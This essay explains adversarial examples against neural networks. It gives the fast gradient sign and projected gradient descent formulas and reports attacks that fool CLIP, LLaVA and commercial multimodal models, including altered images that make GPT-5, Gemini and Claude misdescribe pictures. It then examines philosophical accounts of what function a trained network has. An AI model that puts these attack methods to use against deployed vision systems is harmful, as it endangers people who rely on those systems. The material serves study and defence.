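# Does a neural network that fails under adversarial input still work as intended?

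## How a small change to the input can make an accurate network fail

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually only slightly, to make a neural network give a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In one case, later described in Communications of the ACM, they changed the pixels of a photograph of a yellow school bus too slightly for a person to notice, and the network labelled it an ostrich. Adversarial examples can also be physical objects. When a University of Michigan team put coloured stickers on a stop sign, a network classified it as a 45 mph speed-limit sign.

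Many of the networks that fail in this way are highly accurate on ordinary inputs, so people disagree about whether they work as intended, and can do so even when they accept all the same measurements. Understanding why requires knowing what these networks compute and how an attacker makes them fail.

### Classifiers, training and test accuracy

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour photographs, has ten labels, including frog, ship and truck. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier for CIFAR-10 takes 3,072 numbers and returns one of the ten labels.

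A neural network computes its output using simple units called neurons. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) defines a neuron as a function that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. The neurons form layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous one as its inputs. The last layer produces one score per label, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score.

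The network's weights and biases are its parameters, and there may be many millions of them. To train the network, developers collect examples with correct labels and choose a loss function, which gives a high value when the network's score for the correct label is low. They then use an algorithm to search for parameters that make the average loss over these examples small. In each round, the algorithm computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, and moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After enough rounds, the network makes few errors on the training examples.

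Training lowers the network's average error on the training examples but does not constrain its output for slightly different inputs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out that ordinary supervised training does not specify that the resulting function should resist adversarial examples, so a developer who wants resistance has to build it into the training procedure.

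A network could do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers keep a separate set of labelled examples out of training and measure the share that the finished network labels correctly. This share is called test accuracy, or clean accuracy when it is contrasted with accuracy on altered inputs. It estimates the probability that the network will correctly label a new input from the same source as the test set. A score of 95% on the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10 is good evidence about the next photograph of that kind, but very weak evidence about pictures that the source would almost never produce, even if they closely resemble ones it does produce.

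### The perturbation budget

To find such pictures, Szegedy and colleagues took a correctly classified image, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel within the permitted range of brightness. The exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation method. They tried this on small networks for handwritten digits, on AlexNet (which won the 2012 ImageNet photograph-recognition competition) and on a network with about a billion parameters trained on images from YouTube. For every image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original.

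The change must be small, because an attacker who could change a picture without limit could replace the bus with an ostrich, and the network would then be correct to answer "ostrich". Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change an attacker may make under a stated measure of size. The most common measure is the maximum norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture at once, each by at most 8 levels. Another common measure is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A budget of 0.25 under one measure is not comparable to a budget of 0.25 under the other.

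Where to set the budget is partly a matter of judgement. Goodfellow and colleagues reason that because an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, a classifier should not react to smaller differences. At the other end, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture into uniform grey, which would defeat every classifier. Commonly used budgets are near the lower end. *VanillaBench* (2026) draws on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of attack-resistant networks, whose main categories allow 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

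Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still gets right under the strongest attack tried within a fixed budget. RobustBench measures it with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack, so that results from different laboratories are comparable. If a measured robust accuracy is wrong, it is too high, because a stronger attack within the same budget would make the network fail on more inputs.

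Ordinary noise does far less damage than a deliberate change of the same size, so the direction of a change matters much more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues tested both on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel made the network misclassify every image. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images.

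### How the gradient attack works

An attacker can find a damaging direction using the same mathematics that trained the network. Training computes the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters and adjusts them to reduce the loss. The attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed, computes the slope with respect to the input, and changes the input to increase the loss.

The simplest version takes one step. The attacker starts with an image x whose correct label is y, and runs it through the network to obtain the loss L. A backward pass through the network then gives a slope for every pixel value, positive if brightening that pixel would raise the loss and negative if darkening it would. The attacker keeps only the sign of each slope and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

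x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the parameters and ∇ₓ L for the list of slopes. The sign is enough because the budget lets every pixel move by ε, however steep its slope. As long as the slopes stay constant, no other change within the budget raises the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this as the fast gradient sign method. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that a larger ε makes the method succeed more often but may make the change visible to people.

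Goodfellow and colleagues use a single weighted sum to explain why a change of a few brightness levels can have such a large effect. Suppose the sum has n inputs and the weights have an average absolute size of m. If the attacker raises each input with a positive weight by ε and lowers each input with a negative weight by ε, the total grows by ε · m · n. The budget for each input stays the same as inputs are added, so the effect on the sum grows with their number. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture and a budget of 8/255 per value, the sum grows by about 96 times the average absolute weight. Changing only one value by the same amount would move the sum by about 0.03 times that value's weight.

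The one-step attack is optimal against a classifier that consists of one weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It made errors on 1.6% of the ordinary images and on 99% of the altered ones, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a large change, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them. A deeper network for all ten digits mislabelled 89.4% of its altered images at the same ε, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

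Goodfellow and colleagues' attack has held up better than their explanation for it, that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like weighted sums. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's central assumption, that a network is linear near an ordinary input. The original and altered inputs lay in different linear regions, and the network was markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Many small changes can still add up to a large effect in principle, but this cannot fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable.

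Because the slopes change as the input moves, a single large step can overshoot or head the wrong way. Mądry and colleagues use many small steps:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) )

The attacker begins at a random point within the budget and moves every pixel by a small amount α. The operation Π then brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within that limit. The attacker recomputes the slopes at the new point and repeats the process, typically between 7 and 100 times. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). To test how much a better starting point could help the attacker, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The final losses were similar, and they conjecture that attackers who use only gradients will not find points that are much worse for the network, though they acknowledge that isolated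 worse points may exist.

Both versions require access to the network's parameters, which researchers call white-box access. An attacker without it can often train a substitute network. Szegedy and colleagues found that many of their adversarial examples also misled networks with a different number of layers, or networks trained on entirely different images. In an experiment by Mądry and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network classified 0.0% of the altered images correctly, even though the attack used only the gradients of a second network with the same design but different random starting weights.

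### A worked example with two kinds of feature

Real networks are too complicated for anyone to calculate by hand what an attack will do. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial classification task for which this calculation is possible. The example below is that task with convenient numbers filled in.

The label y is +1 or −1, with equal probability. Each input consists of 10,001 numbers. The first is a strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other 10,000 are weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the label.

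A single weak feature barely predicts the label, since its sign matches the label only about 51.2% of the time. The average of 10,000 independent weak features is much more accurate. It still has a mean of 0.03 times the label, but its variance is 1/10,000, so its standard deviation is 0.01 and its mean lies three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. A classifier that outputs the sign of the average is wrong only when the average falls more than three standard deviations short of its mean, so its clean accuracy is 99.87%. This is higher than the strong feature's 95%, so a training procedure that lowers average error will favour the average. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for one standard linear method, with weak features slightly more informative than these.

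An attacker may shift every number by up to ε = 0.06. The attacker lowers each weak feature by 0.06 when the label is +1 and raises it by 0.06 when the label is −1. This moves the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 times the label to −0.03 times the label. The average keeps the same spread, but its centre is now three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so the classifier's accuracy is 0.13%. No feature has moved by more than 0.06 of its standard deviation. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each shift at random, the shifts would almost have cancelled in the average, and accuracy would have stayed at 99.86%.

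A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate both before and after the attack, because a +1 that the attacker lowers to 0.94 is still positive.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after shifts of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% |

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no combination of the features is both accurate and robust on these data. If a classifier's clean accuracy is 99% or more, its robust accuracy is at most 19%. To do better than 95%, a classifier must follow the weak features in some of the cases where the strong feature points the wrong way. The attacker can make the other 95% of inputs look exactly like those cases, with the strong feature pointing one way and the weak features the other. The classifier then overrules the strong feature where it was right.

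The proof concerns an invented dataset, so it does not show that classifying photographs requires the same choice. Human vision is the usual reason for thinking that it does not. Tsipras and colleagues reply that a network may still depend on fragile features of photographs even if a classifier without that weakness is possible.

Real networks show a similar pattern. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network in the ordinary way, then attacked it by changing each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels. Its accuracy on the 10,000 test pictures fell from 95.2% to 32.7% under the one-step attack and to 3.5% under a 20-step attack. A smaller version of the same network fell from 92.7% to 0.8%. These measurements are from 2017, and both networks and attacks have changed since then.

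### How vulnerable current networks are

Ordinarily trained image classifiers are as easy to defeat as they were then. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports that the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard network design, trained on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.03% to 0.17% when an attack could change each image by up to 0.25 in Euclidean length. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of several training methods, includes an ordinarily trained network whose accuracy fell from 79.43% to practically zero under attack.

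Training on larger and more varied data has not removed the problem either. CLIP, a widely used network, learned from a very large collection of captioned images and can classify pictures into categories it was not specifically trained on. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports the ordinary version's accuracy under AutoAttack on fifteen image collections. Accuracy is 0.00% on ten of them, including ImageNet, and averages 2.69% across all fifteen.

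CLIP is also the vision encoder in many multimodal models, which answer questions about images in ordinary language. The encoder turns a picture into numbers for the language model. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model of this type, with full access to its parameters. They used 500 images from each of four question-answering collections. The model's average accuracy was 54.55% on unaltered images. With a budget of 8/255, a 100-step attack based on a single reference answer reduced it to 12.48%. A stronger attack used several reference answers and was repeated at higher numerical precision on the images where it had failed, which reduced accuracy to 0%. Both attacks had the same budget, so the first result alone would have overstated the model's robustness.

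The attacker can also choose the model's output. Malik and colleagues made the same model produce particular captions in nearly 100% of attempts, although they tried only 25 images with three captions each. They trace the weakness mainly to the vision encoder. Replacing it with one trained to resist attacks leaves an average of 25.92% under the strongest attack. Adding random noise to each image before the model processes it also restores much of the lost accuracy, but this fails against an attacker who knows everything about the defence.

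LLaVA-1.5 is small and old compared with commercial systems, and results obtained with full access do not carry over to them directly. Outsiders cannot compute gradients for a commercial model, so they have to build the altered image on open models and hope that it also works on the commercial one. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), for instance, alters an image so that a vision encoder's output for it matches the output for a chosen target. Success rates are lower than with full access and vary much more. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that an image attack from 2023 succeeded 22% of the time against Google's Bard, 45% against GPT-4V and 86% against Baidu's ERNIE.

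None of those systems is current, but newer ones can also be fooled. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows altered images submitted to GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their ordinary browser interfaces. All three described a panda as a dog, and responded to a picture of a pizza by writing about elephants and their natural environment. These are examples the authors selected, so they show that such attacks can succeed against recent commercial models, but not how often.

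*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) offers some evidence on the other side. The accuracy of Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model from Meta, fell at first but levelled off about 10 percentage points below where it started, even as the perturbations grew stronger. The paper tentatively attributes this to how the model connects vision to language and to the scale of its training data. That may be right, but the plateau could also reflect the limits of the attack, since a large enough perturbation defeats any classifier. The two attacks on LLaVA show how much can depend on the attacker's effort.

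Networks trained to resist attack do better, but are somewhat less accurate on unaltered images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for such networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Eleven of them classify 69.6% to 79.1% of the unaltered pictures correctly, but only 38.8% to 53.6% under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, which allows changes of up to four brightness levels. Adversarial prompts still defeat the trained behaviour of current language models too, though *PHANTOM* (2026) found that the success rate varies widely between models.

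### Does such a network work as intended?

The CIFAR-10 network discussed above labels 95.2% of ordinary pictures correctly and 3.5% of altered ones. One engineer might say it works as intended, because its makers built it to label photographs and it does so very well. Another might say it doesn't, because a truck is still a truck after a change of eight brightness levels, and a network that recognised trucks would label it as one. Measuring the same two accuracies again wouldn't settle their disagreement, which is about what the network had to do and how much its test score proves.

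Three terms help distinguish these disagreements. A specification is a statement of what a system must do, precise enough to check the system's behaviour against. Validity is how strongly a test result supports the claim that the network performs the intended task. Reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function under stated conditions.

A bathroom scale that always shows 5 kg too much illustrates the difference. If its specification requires a reading within 1 kg of the true weight for any load up to 150 kg, the scale violates it every time someone steps on it. Suppose the factory tested the scale by weighing the same load ten times and comparing the readings. All ten agree, but the test has no validity as a check of whether the scale shows true weight, because a scale that is 5 kg off passes as easily as a correct one. The scale's reliability depends on the function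 required of it. Its probability of showing what a person weighs is zero, but it can be almost perfectly reliable for showing how much a person has gained or lost since last month, because the 5 kg error cancels out in the subtraction.

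## What gives a trained network a function

Whether a neural network works as intended depends on its function in the sense of what it is for, as when people say that the function of the heart is to pump blood. This purpose is the standard by which the network's performance counts as success or failure. A metal vessel with holes that lets water through is working if it is a sieve but failing if it is a bucket. The mathematical sense of "function" doesn't provide such a standard. A network that labels a truck as a frog has done nothing wrong in that sense, because its weights produce exactly the scores that the arithmetic requires.

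A network therefore fails under attack only if labelling altered pictures correctly is part of its function. Philosophers have traced the functions of artefacts to the plans of their designers and users, to a history of selection, and to their role in a larger system. These accounts nearly always give a hammer or a chair the same function, but they can give different functions to a network under attack. In a driver-assistance system, for example, a network reports whether each camera picture contains a stop sign, and the car brakes if the network reports one.

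### The plan of the designer or user

The simplest view, that a thing's function is whatever its designer made it for, is too permissive because it implies that a perpetual-motion machine has the function of producing free energy. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, set a stricter condition by tying functions to use plans. A use plan is a series of considered actions, including the handling of objects, that a person takes to reach a goal. Putting water into a coffee pot and ground coffee into a filter is part of a use plan for both the percolator and the grounds.

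Houkes and Vermaas define when a person can justifiably ascribe a capacity to an object as its function. The ascription is relative to a use plan and to an account that supports it, and it has four conditions:

- The person believes that the object has the capacity.
- The person believes that the plan reaches its goals partly because of this capacity.
- The person can justify both beliefs on the basis of the account.
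- The person has passed the plan and these beliefs on to others, or has received the plan along with testimony that its designer holds them.

The engineer who builds the braking system can meet all four conditions for the capacity to recognise stop signs in ordinary photographs. She believes that the network has this capacity, her plan for braking depends on it, thousands of correctly labelled test pictures support her belief, and drivers learn the plan from the manual. She cannot meet the conditions for the capacity to recognise stop signs in altered photographs, because an ordinarily trained network lacks that capacity and she could no longer justify believing otherwise. On this account, the network therefore does not have the function of withstanding attack, even if its makers want it to. If attacks are likely on the road, her plan is bad because it relies on something the network cannot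 do.

Whether a network works as intended depends on the plan for using it. Houkes and Vermaas note that an aspirin tablet is a painkiller for someone who takes an occasional high dose and a blood thinner for someone who takes a low dose every day. Similarly, the same weights could be used to sort holiday photographs, where nobody is trying to fool the network, or to block banned images on a website, where many people are. Only the plan for blocking images depends on accuracy on deliberately altered pictures.

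Manganini's *Bias and Miscomputation* (2025) reports a more sweeping objection by the philosopher Hurshman. Many trained networks reach their outputs in ways nobody understands. Hurshman argues that their designers therefore cannot hold the right kind of beliefs about how the networks work, so these networks have no function in Houkes and Vermaas's sense. Manganini replies that not every machine-learning system is opaque. A broader reply is that none of the four conditions requires knowledge of the mechanism. People took aspirin as a painkiller for some seventy years before anyone found out how it worked, and its long record of success justified this use. Hurshman's point is stronger for new circumstances, because a record of success is evidence of a capacity only in circumstances like those on record, and someone who does not know the mechanism cannot tell which changes will matter.

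### The part played in a larger system

In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed an account of function that does not depend on anyone's plans. On his account, a part's function is its contribution to whichever capacity of the whole system is being explained. The heart's function is to pump blood in an explanation of how oxygen circulates, but to make sounds in an explanation of how a doctor finds a faulty valve with a stethoscope.

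In the braking system, the network contributes a signal that usually comes on when a stop sign is ahead, which partly explains how the car stops at junctions. An attacker could also use the same network as a substitute for someone else's, computing gradients from it to create adversarial examples. In that setting the network contributes the gradients, and it performs its role well if the resulting examples also fool the target network.

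Cummins's account explains well how a system does what it does, but it has no standard of failure of its own. Manganini uses the term "causal-role function" for what an artefact does, given its present physical properties, and contrasts it with what the artefact is supposed to do. When the network outputs a speed limit at a stop sign with stickers on it, on Cummins's account the wrong signal and the missed stop are just facts about what the system does. To call them failures, someone has to choose the capacity that matters, such as stopping at every stop sign that a driver would notice. Cummins's method can then show that the network is the part responsible for the missed stop.

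### The history of selection

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander base the standard on history. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and reproduce. Millikan therefore calls pumping blood the heart's proper function. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has this function, because it has the same ancestry as a healthy one.

The idea also applies to artefacts, and it can give them functions that no designer intended. Manganini's example is high-heeled shoes, whose function would be to restrict their wearers' movements if that effect is what has kept people making them. She adds that a history of selection and a designer's intentions usually lead to the same function, since designers discard versions that do not serve their purpose.

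Training is a selection process too. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) uses the image classifier AlexNet as an example. During training, some pattern of activity inside the network comes to accompany pictures of pandas. Training tends to keep weights that lead from this pattern to the output "panda", because that output is correct for those pictures. Butlin holds that AlexNet performs the function of classifying images, although, like a heart, it has no goals and is not an agent. Gradient descent calculates which way to change the weights, whereas natural selection acts on blind variation, but in both cases the result exists because of what it does.

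This way of grounding functions has a well-known drawback. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) illustrates it with Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person created by a freak physical accident. Swampman has no ancestors, so none of its organs has a selected function. A file of random numbers that happened to match AlexNet's weights would have no selected function either, though it would label every photograph as AlexNet does. On Houkes and Vermaas's account, the file could acquire a function as soon as somebody tested it and planned a use for it.

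### Recognising stop signs or lowering the loss

The training program only lowers the stop-sign network's average loss over the labelled pictures. It never checks whether there was a stop sign in front of the camera. On a literal reading of this history, the network's function is what training selected it to do, which is to keep that loss low on pictures like these.

The same problem arises for a frog that snaps at flies. According to Cappelen and Dever, the philosopher Jerry Fodor asked why the frog should have the concept of a fly rather than the concept of a small, dark, flying thing. If all and only the flies around the frog are small, dark, flying things, the frog eats equally well with either concept, and selection cannot favour one over the other. Similarly, in the network's training set, "stop sign", "picture that the labellers marked as a stop sign" and "picture with the pixel pattern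 that the network picks up" applied to nearly the same pictures.

Suppose labellers mistakenly marked 50 red advertisements as stop signs. Training then pushes the network to repeat the mistake. When the network calls another such advertisement a stop sign, it succeeds if its function is to lower the loss, but fails if its function is to recognise stop signs. Developers who discover errors like these correct the labels and train again, so they evidently treat a low loss as a means to something else. But this only shows what the developers are aiming for, and the existing weights still came from training on all the labels, including the wrong ones.

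Millikan's theory can improve on the literal reading because it also bases a thing's function on where the thing came from. In *In Defense of Proper Functions*, Millikan (1989) holds that an item can have a derived proper function, which comes from the device that produced it. A network is produced by a training procedure. Engineers kept copying and reusing gradient descent because the networks it produced labelled new pictures correctly. They would have abandoned a procedure whose networks had a low loss in training but failed on everything else. The network's derived function is therefore to label new pictures correctly, and a low loss is only a means to that end. Millikan adds that producing devices sometimes have to work under abnormal conditions. Mislabelled training photographs would be one such condition, and would explain why a network might not perform its function.

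This is a good reason to prefer "recognise stop signs" to "lower this loss", but it does not clearly extend the function to attacked pictures. Engineers have mostly chosen training procedures by accuracy on unaltered test pictures, so success on altered ones had little effect on which procedures they kept. Networks trained to resist attack also had altered pictures in their training data, and gradient descent adjusted their weights to reduce errors on those pictures. Withstanding such changes is therefore part of what this training selected for, at least up to the perturbation budget the developers used.

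### Normal conditions and pictures never sampled

A thing can have a function and fail to perform it because the circumstances are wrong. Millikan calls the right circumstances Normal conditions, with a capital N to distinguish them from usual ones. They are the conditions needed to explain how the thing's predecessors performed the function when they succeeded. Such conditions may be rare. Few sperm ever meet an egg, but meeting one is a Normal condition for sperm because every explanation of how a sperm fertilised an egg includes it. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* give another reason not to use frequency to decide what a sign represents. A red face is commonly a sign of sunburn, exertion, overheating or embarrassment, so frequency cannot determine which of them it represents.

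A picture can therefore meet the network's Normal conditions without being in the training sample. Every picture the car's camera takes is new, but most resemble the training pictures in all the ways that mattered for success. An adversarial example is also new, and whether it meets the Normal conditions depends on how the network succeeded in training.

Suppose the network recognised stop signs by their octagonal outline and white letters. A change of eight brightness levels leaves both in place, so the network fails at its function under Normal conditions. Now suppose it relied instead on a faint texture that happened to appear in photographs of stop signs. Any explanation of its past success then has to mention the texture. An attack that removes the texture therefore removes a Normal condition, much as a vacuum deprives lungs of air. The network still has the function of recognising stop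 signs, but it fails to perform it because of the circumstances.

Experiments on which features networks use can help decide between these explanations. Under either explanation, Millikan's Normal conditions have the awkward consequence that a network is excused for more of its failures if it learned a worse method. The more fragile the features it relies on, the more of its failures occur outside its Normal conditions.

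### A detector of something else

Cappelen and Dever imagine a network called StopSignDetector, which makes a light blink when it receives a picture of a stop sign. Its developers trained it on photographs that people had sorted into two piles. Cappelen and Dever argue that it may not be detecting stop signs. It may instead be detecting some structural property of the pixel values, which they call S, that most pictures in the stop-sign pile have and most in the other pile lack. S is probably too complicated for any human mind to grasp. As evidence that training does not settle what S is, they point out that two networks trained on the same data can classify new cases slightly differently. The two networks could even be detecting radically different properties that coincide on nearly every case tested so far.

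On this description, an attacker who makes StopSignDetector miss a stop sign has found a picture that contains a stop sign but lacks S, and so has revealed which property the network was tracking. The light stays off, which is correct for a detector of S. Cappelen and Dever conclude that "misclassification" is not really the right word, because the network could misclassify the picture only if it had been a stop-sign detector.

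They offer this as an objection to anyone who wants to avoid saying that the network's outputs mean anything, and who treats the blinking light merely as reliable evidence of a stop sign, as smoke is evidence of fire. Such an opponent can appeal only to how the network is disposed to respond to each input, and those dispositions follow S. Cappelen and Dever themselves argue that the outputs of AI systems have content, meaning that they are about something, and that factors outside the network, such as its causal history, determine what that is. When they discuss purpose, they list three possible sources without choosing between them: the designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for the system, and the goals of people and system taken together.

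They also concede that the argument is not conclusive. It goes too far when applied to ordinary pictures. They doubt that agreement between S and stop signs on the training pictures gives any reason to expect agreement on new ones. But if S also accompanies stop signs in thousands of pictures not used in training, that is a good reason to expect the same in further pictures from the same source, though it is no reason to expect it in pictures that an attacker has altered specifically to separate S from stop signs.

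Someone who ties functions to use plans can accept that the network responds to S and still call its output a misclassification. A mercury thermometer responds to the volume of the mercury, but it is for measuring temperature, so squeezing the bulb produces a wrong reading. Likewise, nobody's plan for the car mentions S. The plan makes the light a sign of stop signs, so the light is wrong if it stays off in front of one. This holds even for altered pictures, where the engineer could not claim that the network has the capacity to be right. A fever thermometer in a freezer also shows the wrong temperature, although measuring freezers was never its function. But the engineer has no equivalent of the physics that links mercury to temperature, which users can rely on to work out when to trust the reading.

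The network produces the right output by responding to S, but training kept that response because S accompanied the label. If it had not done so in the training pictures, gradient descent would have moved the weights away from S and left the labels unchanged. On the selection account, this favours the label over S as what the network has the function of tracking, but it does not yet favour stop signs over whatever the labellers marked.

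One can get that far by looking at how the output is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories in which a representation's content depends at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that produce or use it. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies Millikan's version to monkeys' warning calls. A call is about the circumstance in which the responding monkeys' behaviour would help them survive. The braking system uses the network's output, and braking is useful at stop signs whether or not the picture has S, so the output is about stop signs.

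This reasoning suits a network that a carmaker has kept because its cars stopped where they should. It is weaker for a newly trained network, whose outputs have so far gone only to the program that computes the loss. Neander would also resist it. She holds that the frog's detector has the function of responding to small, dark, moving things, because these trigger it, even though the frog needs food. Her reasoning would give the network a function close to detecting S.

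Cummins's account is compatible with Cappelen and Dever's description. The network contributes a response to S, and the car stops at ordinary junctions because S and stop signs occur together there. An attack separates S from stop signs without changing how the network responds to S. This counts as a failure only if we consider the whole car and its capacity to stop.

### Whether intentions can fix a function

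Anyone who appeals to the engineer's plan assumes that there is a fact about what she means by "stop sign". Manganini argues that there may be none. Her argument follows a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein's work. Suppose that a woman has never added a number as large as 57, and that she now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another operation, quaddition:

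x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

If so, she should have answered 5. All her earlier sums fit both operations. Kripke considers the images in her mind, her dispositions and several other candidates, and argues that none of them makes it true that she meant addition.

Manganini applies the puzzle to computers. Engineers can state what a program must do in a functional specification, which is a set of formulas in a mathematical language. Her example is a specification for the traffic lights at a crossroads, which requires that the North light or the East light is red at every moment. The formula constrains red lights, rather than green ones, only if its author means red by the word "Red". Manganini shows that two leading theories of correct computation, by Giuseppe Primiero and Raymond Turner, both depend in this way on what the author means. If no fact settles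 what the author means, then no fact settles which function the machine implements. On this argument, more evidence about the machine would not help, because there is no fact to discover.

We can easily use adversarial examples to construct a version of quaddition for image classifiers. Let "quop sign" apply to stop signs in unaltered pictures and, in altered pictures, to whatever the network labels as a stop sign. If the developers have labelled only unaltered pictures, their labels fit "quop sign" as well as "stop sign". Even if the network misses every stop sign in altered pictures, it makes no mistakes about which things in them are quop signs.

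Examining the network itself would not settle what its function is either. Kripke discusses a machine someone built to add. It gives only a finite number of answers in its lifetime, and it can break down. Whether a slipping gear counts as a breakdown depends on what the designer intended, because the designer might have meant to use the slipping.

Manganini assumes, without defending it, Kripke's premise that no fact constitutes meaning something by a sign. Philosophers who think such a fact exists can therefore reject her conclusion along with his. Those who accept the premise need another source of functions, and she finds one in Kripke's response to the puzzle. He holds that people may say someone means addition by "plus" if that person's answers agree often enough with the community's.

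Manganini's equivalent for computers is a theory by Buda and Primiero, in which an artefact is correct when the uses and demands of all its users converge. The users include designers, developers, policymakers, manufacturers and members of the public, and the specification records their agreement after it has formed. In her example, a hardware fault keeps one traffic light red for a few seconds too long, so both lights are red at once. Some pedestrians use the gap to cross, others copy them, and eventually the designer may change the specification to allow for it, which makes the gap part of the lights' function.

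Converging uses give a clear answer for a stop sign with stickers on it. Drivers, pedestrians, carmakers and traffic authorities all treat it as a stop sign, and nobody organises traffic around quop signs. Detecting it is therefore part of the network's function, whatever property the network responds to. But an attacker is also a user, and wants the opposite output. If every use had to converge, a single attacker could deprive the network of its function. Excluding attackers because the network is not for them would be circular, since converging uses are meant to establish what the network is for.

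Manganini drops only the intention to mean something by a sign, and still counts what users want the artefact to do. But if no fact settles whether an engineer means stop signs or quop signs, it is hard to see what settles which of them the engineer wants the car to stop at.

Users' demands have converged much less on how a network should handle changes of a few brightness levels, which no driver can see. A team that sorts photographs from its own cameras may not need accuracy on altered pictures, but a security engineer who adopts the same network depends on it. On Manganini's account, the network has no settled function for such pictures until its users' demands converge in a specification.

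## Which specification the failure breaks

A network that fails under attack can violate one specification while meeting several others. Not every statement about a system is a specification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes Raymond Turner's view that something becomes a specification when people give it "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". When an artefact doesn't match a statement about it, people change the artefact if the statement is a specification and the statement if it is only a description.

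The encyclopedia's example is a phone app. Customers want it to block annoying calls from call centres. To meet this wish, the developers specify that the app must keep a blacklist of call-centre numbers, update it every few days, and reject calls from any number on it. If a call centre switches to a new number the day after an update, its calls get through, even though the app meets its specification and its code has no faults. Turner accepts that developers sometimes revise a specification because it did not capture what their customers wanted.

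### From what the developer wants to the learned weights

In 2018, Ortega, Maini and colleagues distinguished three levels of specification for AI systems. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain them with a robot that moves a mug. In the ideal specification, which describes everything the designer wants, the mug arrives on time and nothing breaks. The design specification is what the designer builds in, such as a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The revealed specification is what the robot does. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) calls the three levels wishes, blueprint and behaviour.

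Several steps separate what the engineer wants from how the stop-sign network in the braking system behaves. She wants the car to brake at every stop sign that an attentive driver would notice. No driver would see a change of eight brightness levels, so her ideal specification requires that such a change make no difference, even if she has never thought about it.

She then writes down requirements that, unlike her original wish, she can check. For instance, the network must correctly label 99% of a held-out set of camera pictures. But those pictures are unaltered, so a network can pass regardless of how it handles altered ones. If she also wants it to handle altered pictures correctly, she has to specify which changes must not affect the label, and up to what size.

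The next step is the loss function. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over n labelled pictures:

(1/n) · Σ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

Each term of the loss depends on the network's scores for a single training picture. Two networks with the same scores on these n pictures have the same loss, even if one of them mislabels every other picture. Rudner and Toner describe how developers of image classifiers want a model that classifies any image correctly but search for one that misclassifies as few training images as possible. The loss leaves out the requirement about small changes, even if earlier steps kept it.

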